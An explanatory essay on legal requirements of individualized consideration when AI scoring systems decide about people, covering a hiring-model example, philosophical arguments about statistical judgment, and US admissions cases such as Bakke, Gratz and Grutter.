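# Individualized consideration in law when AI systems make decisions about people

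## What individualized consideration means and how scoring systems decide

Individualized consideration is an umbrella term for legal requirements that a decision about a person rest on that person's own circumstances. Courts and legislatures have applied it to university admissions, employment, criminal sentencing and the automated processing of personal data, but they have not always meant the same thing by it. The differences matter more now that employers, courts and public agencies use AI systems that score people by what happened to similar people in the past.

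Suppose a woman applies for a counter job at a coffeehouse chain in Mexico. The chain has her answer 42 questions through a WhatsApp chatbot. One question asks how far she agrees that she finds it easy to follow every instruction, and she picks "strongly disagree". A model turns her answers into a score of 0.43, an estimate of the chance that she would still hold the job after 90 days. The chain turns her down because it invites only applicants who score 0.5 or more. Her file also contains a reference letter, which the model did not use. It describes her three years as a warehouse safety officer, when her duties included refusing instructions that broke the safety code. That explains her answer, and her three years in one post suggest she is unlikely to quit within 90 days.

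### From past cases to a decision

The applicant is invented, but the system is close to a real one. *Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026) studies a Mexican hiring platform whose clients include a multinational coffeehouse chain. The platform first collects past cases by giving the 42-question test to a new client's recruits while the client keeps hiring in its usual way. The client's personnel department then records who is still there after 90 days. Three clients produced 8,119 records, with 66.1 percent of workers staying at the coffeehouse chain and 35.8 percent at a consumer goods firm. The records include only people who were hired, so they contain no outcomes for rejected applicants.

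The models represent each worker as 49 numbers, which are the worker's 42 answers on a five-point scale and seven totals for traits such as rule adherence and emotional control. The platform also has most workers' gender, age and education, but the models do not use them. The data includes no work histories.

A learning algorithm then searches the rows for combinations of answers that go with staying. It produces a function, which can be written for one particular firm as

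m(x) = Pr(Y = 1 | X = x),

the probability that a worker stays beyond 90 days (Y = 1) given the answers x. Alidaee and colleagues had no access to the models the platform actually deployed, so they built their own from its data, using random forests, a method that averages the results of many decision trees. Given one worker who stayed and one who left, their model for the coffeehouse chain ranked the stayer higher 89 percent of the time.

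The employer still has to use a cut-off to turn a probability into a yes or a no. The 0.5 in the example comes from a different vendor, pymetrics, which scored people between 0 and 1 on how they played a set of online games. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained its records for 4.2 million applications. Scores under 0.5, which made up 41.8 percent of applications, became "do not recommend". Since a position drew 2,404 applications on average, a hiring manager was unlikely to look at those any further, and Bommasani and colleagues count them as rejections. The data don't determine the cut-off, and some pymetrics clients preferred coloured bands or five tiers. The vendor's past cases were also looser. It trained each model to tell at least 50 current employees apart from random profiles in its database, so a high score meant resemblance to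 people already in the job.

Read literally, the applicant's 0.43 describes a group. Suppose that 100 past recruits gave answers like hers and 43 of them stayed. Suppose also that 20 of the 100 had once held a job for several years, and that 16 of these stayed, against 27 of the other 80. The figures are made up but the arithmetic is general. With z standing for the unrecorded fact,

m(x) = Σ Pr(Y = 1 | x, z) · Pr(z | x), summed over the values of z.

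The score averages over all the information the model lacks. For an applicant among the 20, the better estimate is 16 in 20, or 0.80. So the score can be exactly right for the 100 as a group and badly off for her. Binns (2020) points out in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that a deployed model gives the same outcome to any people who share the same recorded features, whatever else distinguishes them.

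Unlike an applicant's height, her score depends on whose model calculates it. Alidaee and colleagues ran 172,242 later applications through the models of all three firms and found the rankings almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.11. The same 42 answers could put her near the top of the queue at another employer.

The platform could add the letter only if it had recorded the same kind of fact, in the same form, for past recruits whose outcomes it knew. Those recruits may not include a warehouse safety officer who answered as she did, in which case the model has nothing to learn from.

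The job applicant's problem also differs from the better-known problem of bad data. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells the story of an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. It took a conscientious official to find the error. The job applicant's record contains no error, so a right to have false data corrected would not help her. She may not even know that there is a score to contest. In *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a 2026 class action, two plaintiffs allege that a vendor used hidden AI to score unsuspecting job seekers from 0 to 5. No court has made a finding on that allegation yet, but applicants who don't know they are being scored could not supply a fact that the score leaves out.

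### Rules and standards

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes a rule, whose content is set before people act, from a standard, whose content is set afterwards, when someone applies it to what they did. For example, "Invite everyone who scores 0.5 or more" is a rule, while "Invite applicants who are likely to stay" would be a standard.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of a rule and a standard from the bail system of Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Under a court-approved settlement of 2019, people arrested for most misdemeanors are released promptly on a general order, a rule that leaves the magistrate nothing to decide. In the more serious misdemeanor cases, a magistrate may require money for release only on "clear and convincing evidence" that the person might flee or endanger the public. This standard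 specifies the relevant dangers and how strong the proof must be, but leaves the magistrate to judge whether the defendant's case meets it.

Rules are predictable and treat identical cases identically. But a rule written in advance catches some people it should have let through, as it did the job applicant, and lets through some it should have caught.

A trained model with a cut-off counts as a rule, even though nobody wrote its contents down in words. The chain had fixed both the function and the threshold before she opened the chatbot. Such a rule need not be crude. Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as a separate question from when its content is set. The chain's rule takes 49 inputs and lets the effect of one answer depend on the others, while a manager applying the open-ended standard "hire people who will stay" might look only at the last employer's name.

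### Mechanical and holistic combination

Decision-makers also differ in how they combine the facts they have. A mechanical rule combines the same facts in the same way for everyone. In holistic assessment, a person weighs the facts together without fixing any weights in advance. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) defines this approach as using judgment, insight or intuition instead of a formula.

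The two methods can start from the same information. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) shows this with five imaginary candidates for a management post. Each candidate is scored out of 5 on a cognitive test, a conscientiousness questionnaire, biographical data and a structured interview.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 | Candidate 5 |
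|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Conscientiousness | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Biography | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Interview | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Total with equal weights | 15 | 13 | 11 | 13.5 | 17 |
| Total with test and interview doubled | 22 | 20.5 | 16 | 19.5 | 25 |
| Recruiter's overall rating | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Equal weights plus that rating | 18 | 16.5 | 14.5 | 15.5 | 19.5 |

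Candidate 4 finishes ahead of candidate 2 when the weights are equal, but behind when the weights on the test and the interview are doubled. People choose these weights, but they choose them once, for all candidates. People can also supply the inputs. The interview score, for example, is an interviewer's impression turned into a number.

A recruiter who judges holistically might let a strong interview outweigh a weak test for one candidate but give the interview little weight for the next. Kuncel and colleagues report that human judges often weight the same evidence differently for different people. This sometimes reflects insight into an unusual case and is sometimes noise, meaning unwanted variation between decisions on equivalent cases.

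A holistic decision-maker does not necessarily use more facts than a scoring system. Manchanda and colleagues fitted small decision trees, at most five yes-or-no questions deep, to the bail decisions of 21 Harris County magistrates, who hear from both sides and have wide discretion. For 17 of the 21, a tree reproduced at least 85 percent of the decisions, using facts such as age, pending cases and earlier revocations of bail. That figure somewhat overstates the trees' accuracy, because the researchers had first set aside the cases that no good small tree could predict, about 18 percent of the total. A tree that matches a magistrate's decisions also does not prove that the magistrate considered nothing else.

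The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of the cases that were set aside and traced every one to an error on a form, charges in another county, or a detail from the hearing that the data lacked. One defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. The court data recorded only the missed appearance, but the magistrate learned the reason at the hearing and released him without requiring money. The job applicant was rejected because of the same kind of gap in the data, but here someone with the power to act on the missing fact heard about it.

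### Three senses of the demand

The applicant could object to her rejection on any of three grounds: nobody considered her years as a safety officer, a single number decided the outcome, or no person with the power to approve her application ever looked at her case. Each objection corresponds to a different sense of individualized consideration in law.

- (a) The facts sense: the decision-maker must consider more facts about this particular person.
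- (b) The weight sense: no single factor may have a fixed or decisive weight.
- (c) The human sense: a human with authority to depart from the rule must decide.

An employer can satisfy any one of these senses and fail the other two. To satisfy only the facts sense, the chain could record how long its recruits worked in past jobs and what their duties were, wait for the outcomes and retrain the model. With the invented figures above, the applicant's score rises from 0.43 to 0.80 and she gets her interview. The formula is still fixed, the score still determines the outcome, and no person takes part. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) presents individualization as "an information concept" and lists adding inputs to a model as one way to achieve it. On that view the retrained system is an improvement for her, but it doesn't help the next applicant, whose explanation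 depends on some other fact that nobody recorded.

A system that meets only the weight sense is harder to construct. The chain could drop the cut-off and have a language model weigh the same 42 answers as a whole and pick the people to invite. The letter would still go unread and no human would decide, but nobody would have assigned any answer a fixed weight. It is debatable whether that is enough, because the model may have implicit weights, and these may count even though nobody chose them. In an experiment in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), Gemini Flash 2.0, a Google model, rated freelancers from 0 to 10 for a project, and a regression then recovered the implicit weights behind the ratings.

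The chain's existing model shows that it is also unclear whether the weight sense applies to a model's inputs or to its score. In a random forest, no single answer has a constant effect, because its effect depends on the other answers, but the resulting score alone decides the outcome. The chain arguably complies already if the weight sense applies to the 42 answers, but plainly does not if it applies to the score. Much of the legal argument over scoring systems depends on which reading a court adopts.

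The human sense is the easiest to meet without meeting the others. The chain appoints a recruiter with full authority to override the model, and shows him the score and the answers but not the file. He sees 0.43 and rejects her, as he rejects everyone under 0.5. A human with discretion has made the decision, but he hasn't read her letter and a single number still determined the outcome.

This sense requires a human with authority over the decision, and a person can take part in the procedure without having that authority. In the table, the recruiter gives each candidate an overall rating, which the formula adds as a fifth item. He rates candidates 2 and 3 highest and candidate 5 second from the bottom, but candidate 5 still comes first. He has discretion only in a variant that Meijer and colleagues also describe, where he may change the final total after seeing it.

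Binns describes a stricter ideal, which he calls individual justice, of assessing each case on its own and disregarding any apparent lessons from similar earlier cases. No scoring system could meet this ideal, because scores are based entirely on earlier cases. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether morality requires anything like it, and none of the three senses of individualized consideration does.

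Fields of law differ in which sense they stress. US university admissions law mainly stresses the weight sense, because the Supreme Court's 2003 cases on race-conscious admissions depended largely on whether a university gave race a fixed number of points. Employment law mainly stresses the facts sense, since discrimination law requires an employer to look at what a worker can do rather than at the average for her group. Sentencing law also stresses the facts sense, though the Wisconsin Supreme Court added a requirement about weight in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Huq recounts that the court held a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. Data protection law mainly stresses the human sense, because Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right against decisions "based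 solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

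## Arguments for and against a right to be treated as an individual

The woman whom the coffeehouse chain turned down could object that the chain judged her by what other people had done. *Differences That Make a Difference* describes a similar case. An employer is wary of young women because some of them leave to raise children, and an ambitious applicant who never considered leaving protests, "Don't judge me by my group!" Philosophers have turned this protest into an argument for a moral right, one that would hold whether or not any statute backs it:

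1. People are entitled to be judged as individuals.
2. A decision that rests on group statistics does not judge a person as an individual.
3. So such a decision wrongs the person, even when it is accurate.

The US Supreme Court supported a right to be treated as an individual in *Miller v. Johnson* (1995), which Munch and Knudsen quote in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*. Under that decision, the government must treat citizens as individuals and not simply as components of a racial, religious, sexual or national class. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1977 that detaining someone preventively on an actuarial prediction is unjust, however accurate the prediction, "because that denies his claim to equal respect as an individual" (quoted in Jorgensen 2021, *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*).

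The conclusion follows only if "as an individual" means the same thing in both premises. If it means "without any generalizing", it is doubtful that anyone has a right to be treated that way. If it means something more modest, a statistical decision may satisfy the right.

### Schauer on generalization

Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all judgment relies on generalization, so statistical decisions are not a special kind of decision, and the choice is between better and worse generalizations. In Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004), he points to car insurance, where most people accept rates that actuaries set from group records. The article also cites pit bulls, which made up 1 percent of American dogs but a disproportionate share of dog-bite cases.

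Schauer calls a claim like "pit bulls are dangerous" a nonspurious but non-universal generalization. It is non-universal because most members of the group lack the trait, and nonspurious because the trait is more common in the group than outside it. If 2 percent of one breed and 0.2 percent of all dogs bite someone badly, knowing a dog's breed helps predict the risk, even though 98 percent of the breed do not bite anyone badly.

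Evidence that looks personal also rests on generalizations about groups. Liu and Liang (2020) give the example of someone who hears one person call another "sweetie" and infers that they are a couple. The inference is sound only because people who use such words usually are. They quote Schauer's view that "what appears to be an individualized analysis is simply an aggregate of stereotypes". The job applicant's reference letter suggests that she will stay, but that inference relies on the generalization that people who have held one post for three years tend to stay in the next one.

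On this view she still has a complaint, but it is about accuracy. Her score of 0.43 and the 0.80 that allows for her job history are both group rates, and the chain used the less accurate one when it had the better one in its files. If the second premise means that judging someone individually excludes generalization, then the recruiter who reads her letter fails to judge her individually, just as the model that ignores it does.

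Schauer accepts that employers and officials must sometimes set aside even statistically sound generalizations for the sake of justice. That leaves open whether some generalizations are objectionable because of whose conduct they draw on. Two predictions may be equally accurate, though one rests on what a person did and the other on what people like her did. Jorgensen thinks this difference is the important one. She denies that the problem is a lack of personalization, since actuarial methods can tailor treatment to a person more finely than broad legal categories do. She objects that these methods respond to how others have acted, not to how the person being judged has acted.

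### Lippert-Rasmussen on available information

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a Danish political philosopher, offers a more modest reading. In his 2011 definition, quoted by Munch and Knudsen, X treats Y as an individual if and only if X's treatment of Y draws on "all relevant information, statistical or non-statistical, reasonably available to X".

In an invented case used to test Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of treating someone as an individual, Muhammad applies to a prestigious college. Parker, the head of admissions, glances at his CV and discards it because the name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate and Parker doesn't want to risk admitting a criminal. Under the definition, Parker fails to treat Muhammad as an individual because he could have learned more about Muhammad's likely conduct from the CV than from the group's crime rate.

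The definition is close to the facts sense of individualized consideration, and it makes the second premise false as a general claim. Under this definition, a model treats people as individuals if it uses all the relevant information available, and an interviewer who ignores a relevant base rate fails to do so. Its requirements depend on how "reasonably" is interpreted. The coffeehouse chain had the letter on file, but a firm with thousands of applications per post could argue that it cannot reasonably be expected to read every letter.

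Lippert-Rasmussen also doubts that more individualized treatment is always worth having. According to Jorgensen, he argues that it can leave a person worse off and can conflict with the equal application of law and the fair sharing of burdens. For instance, a driver with a dangerous commute pays less under a flat insurance premium than under one that reflects all the facts about her. The political philosopher Annabelle Lever, who discusses police stop-and-search of young black men, reports Lippert-Rasmussen's view that there is nothing obviously wrong with statistical discrimination in itself.

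Benjamin Eidelson, a legal philosopher at Harvard, objects that the definition turns a particular way of wronging someone into a general duty of "epistemic conscientiousness", a duty to inform oneself properly. Suppose Parker had nothing to go on but the name. He would then have met the definition by using all the available information, yet his treatment of Muhammad seems no better. Lippert-Rasmussen could answer that something else makes the treatment wrong in that case, perhaps the harm to people who are already badly off. But then the failure to individualize no longer explains the wrong, and the main argument fails.

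### Eidelson on respect for choices

Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, agrees with Schauer that the duty to treat people as individuals cannot be a duty to avoid generalizing. He describes it as a duty of recognition respect, which means taking proper account of a morally important property of persons, in this case their autonomy. On his account, a decision-maker must give reasonable weight to the available evidence of how a person has shaped her own life, and must not belittle that person's capacity to choose when judging what she will choose.

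The applicant's reference letter is evidence of the first kind, because it records how she chose to do her last job. A chain that has the letter but gives it no weight wrongs her, even if she later quits. So on Eidelson's account an accurate decision can still wrong someone, but in a narrower range of cases. A recruiter who does not read the letter wrongs her in the same way as one who relies on a model that cannot use it. The score of 0.43 does not by itself deny her capacity to choose, since it leaves open that she will stay, but a manager who treats it as proof that people like her never stick at anything would be denying it. David Wasserman, who gave a similar account in 1991, objected to reasoning that ignores a man's "capacity to diverge from his associates or from his past".

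Munch and Knudsen reply that autonomy and individuality are distinct, since someone who wrongfully locks a person up disregards her autonomy but not obviously her individuality. They propose that the duty is to notice people's agency, including the agency they exercise as members of groups that act together. In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly argues that each version of the idea that people should be treated as individuals either misses some cases of wrongful stereotyping or doesn't adequately explain why they are wrong.

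Jorgensen proposes a right, limited to criminal law, that forbids the state to impose extra law enforcement burdens on some people because of wrongdoing by others. The state may still use statistical predictions if people can know which variables count and control them through their own choices, and if it shares the unavoidable burdens fairly or outweighs them with benefits to the same people. This gives a person a reason to object to a prediction based on his neighbourhood, even an accurate one, without ruling out a prediction based on his own recent offences.

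### The 100 prisoners

A puzzle in evidence law seems to support the argument directly. A film shows 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attacking a guard while one stands aside, but it is too blurred to identify anyone. Prosecutors charge one of the 100 and have no other evidence. The probability that he took part is 0.99.

The law puts no number on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but suppose it is 0.95. Now take a prisoner in a different case, who is as likely to be innocent as guilty until a witness says he took part. The witness gives the right answer 95 percent of the time, whether the man took part or not. The probability of guilt is then

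(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95.

Most people would convict on the witness's word but not on the film, even though convicting on the film would imprison one innocent person in every 100 convictions and convicting on the witness's word would imprison five on average. Accuracy therefore doesn't explain their refusal to convict on the film.

Courts have also been reluctant to base liability in civil cases on probability alone. Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* cites a 1945 Massachusetts ruling that "mathematical chances" are not enough for liability, and notes that courts ask for "individualized evidence" instead.

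David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) explain the reluctance by appealing to sensitivity, the idea that evidence should depend on whether the accusation is true. If one of the rioters had stood aside, the film would have shown 98 attackers, and the probability of his guilt would still have been 0.98. If he had stood aside in front of the witness, she would probably have cleared him. This difference matters for deterrence, as the following figures show for a court that convicts at a 0.95 probability of guilt.

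| Evidence | Chance of conviction if he joins in | Chance of conviction if he stands aside | Difference his choice makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film alone, all 100 charged | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Witness | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

A prisoner who expects the court to convict on the film has no legal reason to stay out of the riot.

A related difference, based on Martin Smith's idea of normic support, is whether an error would need explaining. Huq illustrates it with a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. If the owner, who is out, wrongly guesses that the screen is blue, the error needs no explanation, but if a friend looks at it and wrongly sees blue, something has gone wrong with her eyes. Similarly, a false conviction based on the film would be bad luck, while one based on the witness's testimony would mean that she lied or made a mistake.

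Jorgensen prefers to ask whether the evidence is resilient, meaning that few further pieces of information would bring the probability below the threshold. If another witness, also right 95 percent of the time, said the prisoner stood aside, the probability would fall from 0.99 to 0.84 in his case, but the same contradiction would lower it from 0.95 to 0.50 in the witness case. The witness's evidence is therefore more resilient only if such a contradiction is less likely to turn up once somebody has seen the man.

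Liu and Liang note that some theorists doubt the distinction altogether, for the reason Schauer gives: the witness's 95 percent is itself a frequency, based on how often witnesses are right.

The puzzle applies only to some uses of AI. Freezing a customer's account because a model flagged suspected money laundering accuses him of past wrongdoing, and he can object that honest conduct would not have prevented the freeze. The job applicant's score is a prediction rather than an accusation, and Huq sees no obvious objection to basing predictions on population-wide evidence. Legislators rely on such evidence when they require seat belts and school vaccinations.

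### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Even if people have a right to individual treatment, they may not have a right to a human decision-maker. Huq examines whether they have this second right when the state makes decisions about them, such as those on bail and welfare benefits. He points out that people choose a model's data, features and goals, so every machine decision already contains human judgment. A right to a human decision must therefore mean that a person steps in after the machine has classified someone, which is the human sense of individualized consideration. He tests the possible grounds for such a right and finds all of them weak.

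The US Constitution's guarantee of due process requires procedures that keep errors acceptably low across all cases, not a correct result for each person. Huq reads the evidence as showing that machines often make fewer errors than people at tasks both can do, so the argument from accuracy tends to favour the machine.

People may value taking part in a decision even if doing so doesn't change the outcome. Huq answers that the law seldom protects participation for its own sake. A defendant's right to choose a lawyer, for example, protects the choice of a representative rather than participation itself. He also doesn't accept that a human hearing is always more dignified than a machine's decision. An applicant for welfare may have to let a powerful stranger go through her failings in public, and the stranger may dislike her. A machine doesn't judge her in that way. Some people want a human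 to decide because they hope for mercy, but nobody has a right to it.

Reason-giving is the strongest ground for a right to be treated as an individual, because people have information about themselves that a model lacks. An official found the mistake that caused an Arkansas woman to lose her housing assistance, and a right to human review might help others like her. Huq replies that undeserving applicants will also appeal, and that wealth and social class may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case.

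An invented example illustrates his reply. A system rejects 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly. Forty of those 50 claimants appeal, and so do 200 whose claims the system rightly rejected. The reviewer grants 80 percent of the valid appeals, which corrects 32 errors. If she also grants 10 percent of the invalid ones, she adds 20 errors, and the total falls from 50 to 38. If she grants 20 percent of the invalid ones, she adds 40, and the total rises to 58. Whether the review is worthwhile also depends on which errors matter more. In the second case, 18 wrongful rejections and 40 wrongful grants remain, so someone who thinks a wrongful rejection is twice as bad as a wrongful grant should still want the review. Huq warns against treating wrongful grants as harmless, because a defendant released by mistake may commit a violent crime.

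He adds that new reasons are often irrelevant, because the law has fixed in advance which facts count. Where a model lacks an important fact, he would improve the model for everyone instead of correcting one case at a time. But some facts, like the applicant's years as a safety officer, may be too rare among past recruits for a model to learn from, which weakens his last point.

Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means could support a right to individual treatment. Germany's Constitutional Court relied on human dignity in 2006 when it overturned a law that let the state shoot down hijacked planes. Huq replies that designers can give a model individual evidence, and that human officials often rely on generalizations. He concedes that findings about the past raise the problem of the 100 prisoners, but argues that the interest in deterrence belongs to the state,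 so the individual has no complaint.

This is the least convincing step in his argument. The prisoner who stood aside has his own interest in a system where standing aside keeps him out of trouble. Jorgensen's demand that people be able to avoid the burdens of law enforcement through their own choices reflects that interest. But it supports a limit on the evidence the state may use against someone, not a right to a human decision-maker.

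Huq also considers whether human involvement might slow the state down, guard against automation bias or check the power of large organizations. He thinks audits and other institutional reforms would serve those goals better than a right that depends on scattered individuals to enforce it.

He tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". Under this right, the machine must not rely on flawed training data, and it must meet common industry standards and respect due process, privacy and equality. He would also keep machines away from decisions that need ethical judgment, and from decisions with too little historical data or no measurable outcome to predict.

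In statistics, a model is calibrated when its estimates match the actual frequencies. The applicant's 0.43 is calibrated for her group. Huq means more than this by the word, but even a system with good data and regular audits could reject her without her letter being read.

### Binns on individual justice

Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, defends the claim that Huq rejects. His 2020 paper traces the ideal of individual justice to Aristotle's remark that there are matters on which no general statement can be right. German lawyers call this ideal *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns 2022) argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it, because a reviewer can consider information that the model never had and kinds of reasons that nobody built into it. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes 2022) likewise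 argues that predictive algorithms in court are incompatible with the law's commitment to individualized justice.

If individual justice is a value separate from accuracy, Huq's evidence about error rates does not refute it, though the extra errors still weigh against it. But a defender of the ideal has to explain why a person should want a decision based only on her own case if that decision is more likely to be wrong. The defender also has to answer Schauer's reply, since a reviewer who reads the applicant's letter draws on what she knows about other people's careers.

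Binns himself raises two difficulties. Individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and organizations may apply human judgment unevenly, so that only some people get individual justice. The second difficulty resembles Huq's worry about appeals. If recruiters read the files only of applicants who phone to complain, less confident applicants are judged by their scores alone.

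### Experiments on perceived justice

Several of these arguments appeal to what people find degrading or unfair. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) tested such reactions in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, using three studies with participants in the United Kingdom. They invented cases in which a computer refused someone a loan, a promotion or the cheapest car insurance, moved a passenger off an overbooked flight, or froze a bank account.

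In the laboratory, 19 people talked through 15 such cases. Some found the decisions impersonal, and one participant's words became the paper's title. Many objected to statistical inference itself. When the explanation cited a similar past employee who had performed badly, one participant answered that there might have been other influences in his case. Others accepted the decisions, especially when the person could have acted differently. One accepted refusing a loan to a man with unpaid debts because he had already shown that he could not repay. These responses fit Jorgensen's distinction between a person's own conduct and other people's conduct better than they fit a general dislike of statistics.

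In their online studies, Binns and colleagues compared four styles of explanation, which listed how much each factor counted, stated what would have had to be different for a better result, described a similar past case, or gave figures for the person's demographic group. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "The decision-making process was fair". When 325 people in five groups each saw only one style, or no explanation, the style made little difference to their ratings. When 65 people saw the same applicant turned down four times, each time with a different explanation, they rated the process less fair if the explanation described a similar past case than if it stated what would have changed the result.

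The applicant and the facts were the same each time, and only the explanation varied. So whether people feel that a decision ignores the individual may depend on how an organization describes the decision as well as how it makes it. An insurer could make its process seem fairer by changing only the wording.

Ratings of fair process and deserved outcome were closely correlated (0.69). A 2001 review of 45 studies in organizations and other institutions had found a correlation of 0.48. People seem to connect procedure and outcome when computers decide much as they do when human officials decide.

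The studies do not show that people consider human decisions fairer, because none of the scenarios included a human decision-maker for comparison. The participants also had nothing at stake and no way to appeal. Some of their objections were not about the machine. One participant said of a refused applicant that "if you just ask them more questions you could find out they're fine", and then suggested making the algorithm more complicated.

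## University admissions: weighing the whole applicant without a fixed formula

From 1978 to 2023, the US Supreme Court let universities consider an applicant's race only if they also considered the applicant as an individual. This condition came from strict scrutiny, the test courts apply whenever government classifies people by race. Under that test, a university must have a compelling reason for using race, and its method must be "narrowly tailored", meaning it uses race no more than that reason requires. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act applies the same limits to private universities that take federal money.

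### Bakke and the Harvard plan

The medical school of the University of California at Davis kept 16 of its 100 places for disadvantaged applicants from designated minority groups. Allan Bakke, a rejected white applicant, sued. In *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), four justices would have upheld the programme and four would have struck it down under Title VI. Justice Lewis Powell, who cast the deciding vote, ordered the school to admit Bakke but also held that universities could use race in a different way. No other justice joined his reasoning on that point, yet it governed practice for decades.

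Powell accepted that a university has a compelling interest in a student body that is diverse in experience and talent as well as race. Reserved places did not serve that interest, and they denied Bakke what Powell called the "right to individualized consideration without regard to his race". He preferred Harvard College's approach, in which race could be a "plus" in an applicant's file without shielding that applicant from comparison with everyone else.

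Harvard illustrated the approach with three applicants competing for its last few places. A is the child of a successful black physician and has great academic promise. B is a black applicant from a poor inner-city family, with weaker grades but proven energy and leadership. If the committee has already admitted many students like A and few like B, it may prefer B, and if the reverse is true, it may prefer A. C is a white student whose extraordinary artistic talent might put him ahead of both. How much any quality counts depends on the rest of the applicant's file and on who else has been admitted. Powell added that the weights could change from year to year.

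In *Bakke*, Justice Powell foresaw the complaint that considering race as one factor among many was the Davis programme in a subtler form. He answered that reserved seats show on their face an intent to discriminate, and that courts should otherwise presume a university's good faith until an applicant shows that it does not really compare individuals.

### The Michigan points table

Twenty-five years later the U.S. Supreme Court tested two University of Michigan admissions systems against Powell's standard. *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003) concerned the undergraduate college, where a counsellor filled in a worksheet worth up to 150 points, with up to 110 for academic factors. A Michigan resident received 10 points, the child of a graduate 4, an outstanding essay up to 3, and personal achievement or leadership up to 5. An applicant received 20 points for membership in an underrepresented minority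 group, attendance at a disadvantaged or predominantly minority high school, or recruitment as an athlete. A score of 100 or more generally meant admission, and one between 75 and 89 meant delay or postponement.

Here are three invented Michigan residents with equal academic records:

| | Minority applicant | Gifted pianist | Recruited athlete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic factors | 70 | 70 | 70 |
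| Michigan residence | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Personal achievement (at most 5) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Essay (at most 3) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 20-point category | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 88 | 100 |
| Guideline | Admit | Delay or postpone | Admit |

The Court held the system unlawful by six votes to three. It accepted diversity as a compelling interest the same day, but objected to the way the worksheet pursued that aim. Every minority applicant received the same 20 points, and a counsellor had to check only whether the applicant belonged to one of the listed groups, not what that person would bring to the college. Harvard's A and B would have received identical bonuses, while C could have received at most 5 points even if his talent "rivaled that of Monet or Picasso".

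The bonus was also decisive in practice. It supplied a fifth of the points needed for admission, and the university agreed that it admitted virtually every qualified minority applicant. Powell had allowed race to count only if it was not decisive in this way.

Michigan pointed out that some applicants did get individual attention. From 1999, a counsellor could flag a file for a review committee, which was free to ignore the points. The pianist was eligible for this review, because residents needed 80 points to qualify. But the Court replied that such review was "the exception and not the rule" and came only after the automatic points had decided most cases. It also said that the volume of applications did not excuse the university from reading them.

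The 20 points that athletes received in *Gratz* raised no constitutional problem, because athletic recruitment is not a racial classification. The Court required individualized consideration only when a university used race, and it gave applicants no general right to have someone weigh their whole file. California, Florida and Texas guaranteed public university places to a fixed percentage of the top students at each high school, a method as mechanical as any points table. Justice David Souter, who dissented, saw "nothing unconstitutional" in these plans.

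### The law school's holistic review

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), decided the same day as *Gratz v. Bollinger*, concerned Michigan's law school, which also favoured minority applicants for the sake of diversity. The school wanted a "critical mass" of minority students, enough that they would not feel isolated or like spokespersons for their race. But its admissions officers read each file, including a personal statement, letters of recommendation and an essay on what the applicant would contribute, and they gave no predetermined bonus for race. The school often accepted white applicants with lower grades and test scores than minority applicants it rejected, which the Court took as evidence that other kinds of diversity counted too.

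The Court upheld this system by five votes to four. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that individualized consideration requires a university to use race "in a flexible, nonmechanical way". Only she and Justice Stephen Breyer voted both to strike down the worksheet and to uphold the law school's system. The weight sense of individualized consideration decided the cases, because both systems considered many facts and employed people to apply them, but only the college had fixed in advance how much race counted.

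### The objection that holistic review hides its weights

Souter thought the difference between the college and the law school was one of candour. He argued that a "plus" for race has to be worth something, and that the college "simply does by a numbered scale" what the law school did through holistic review. He was tempted to give Michigan an extra point for frankness. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg warned that universities barred from using open preferences would turn to disguised ones, for instance by encouraging applicants to write about their cultural traditions.

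The four justices who dissented in *Grutter* argued that holistic review is also unlawful if it conceals a formula. Chief Justice William Rehnquist compared the racial make-up of the law school's applicants with that of the people it admitted. African-Americans were 9.7 percent of applicants and 9.4 percent of those admitted in 1995, and 7.5 and 7.3 percent in 2000. In the years between, the two figures were never more than about one percentage point apart. In 2000 the school also admitted all 12 African-American applicants in one band of grades and test scores, but only 2 of the 12 Hispanic applicants in the same band. Rehnquist concluded that the school was trying to match its admissions to the racial proportions of its applicants, and that its stated goal of a "critical mass" was a cover.

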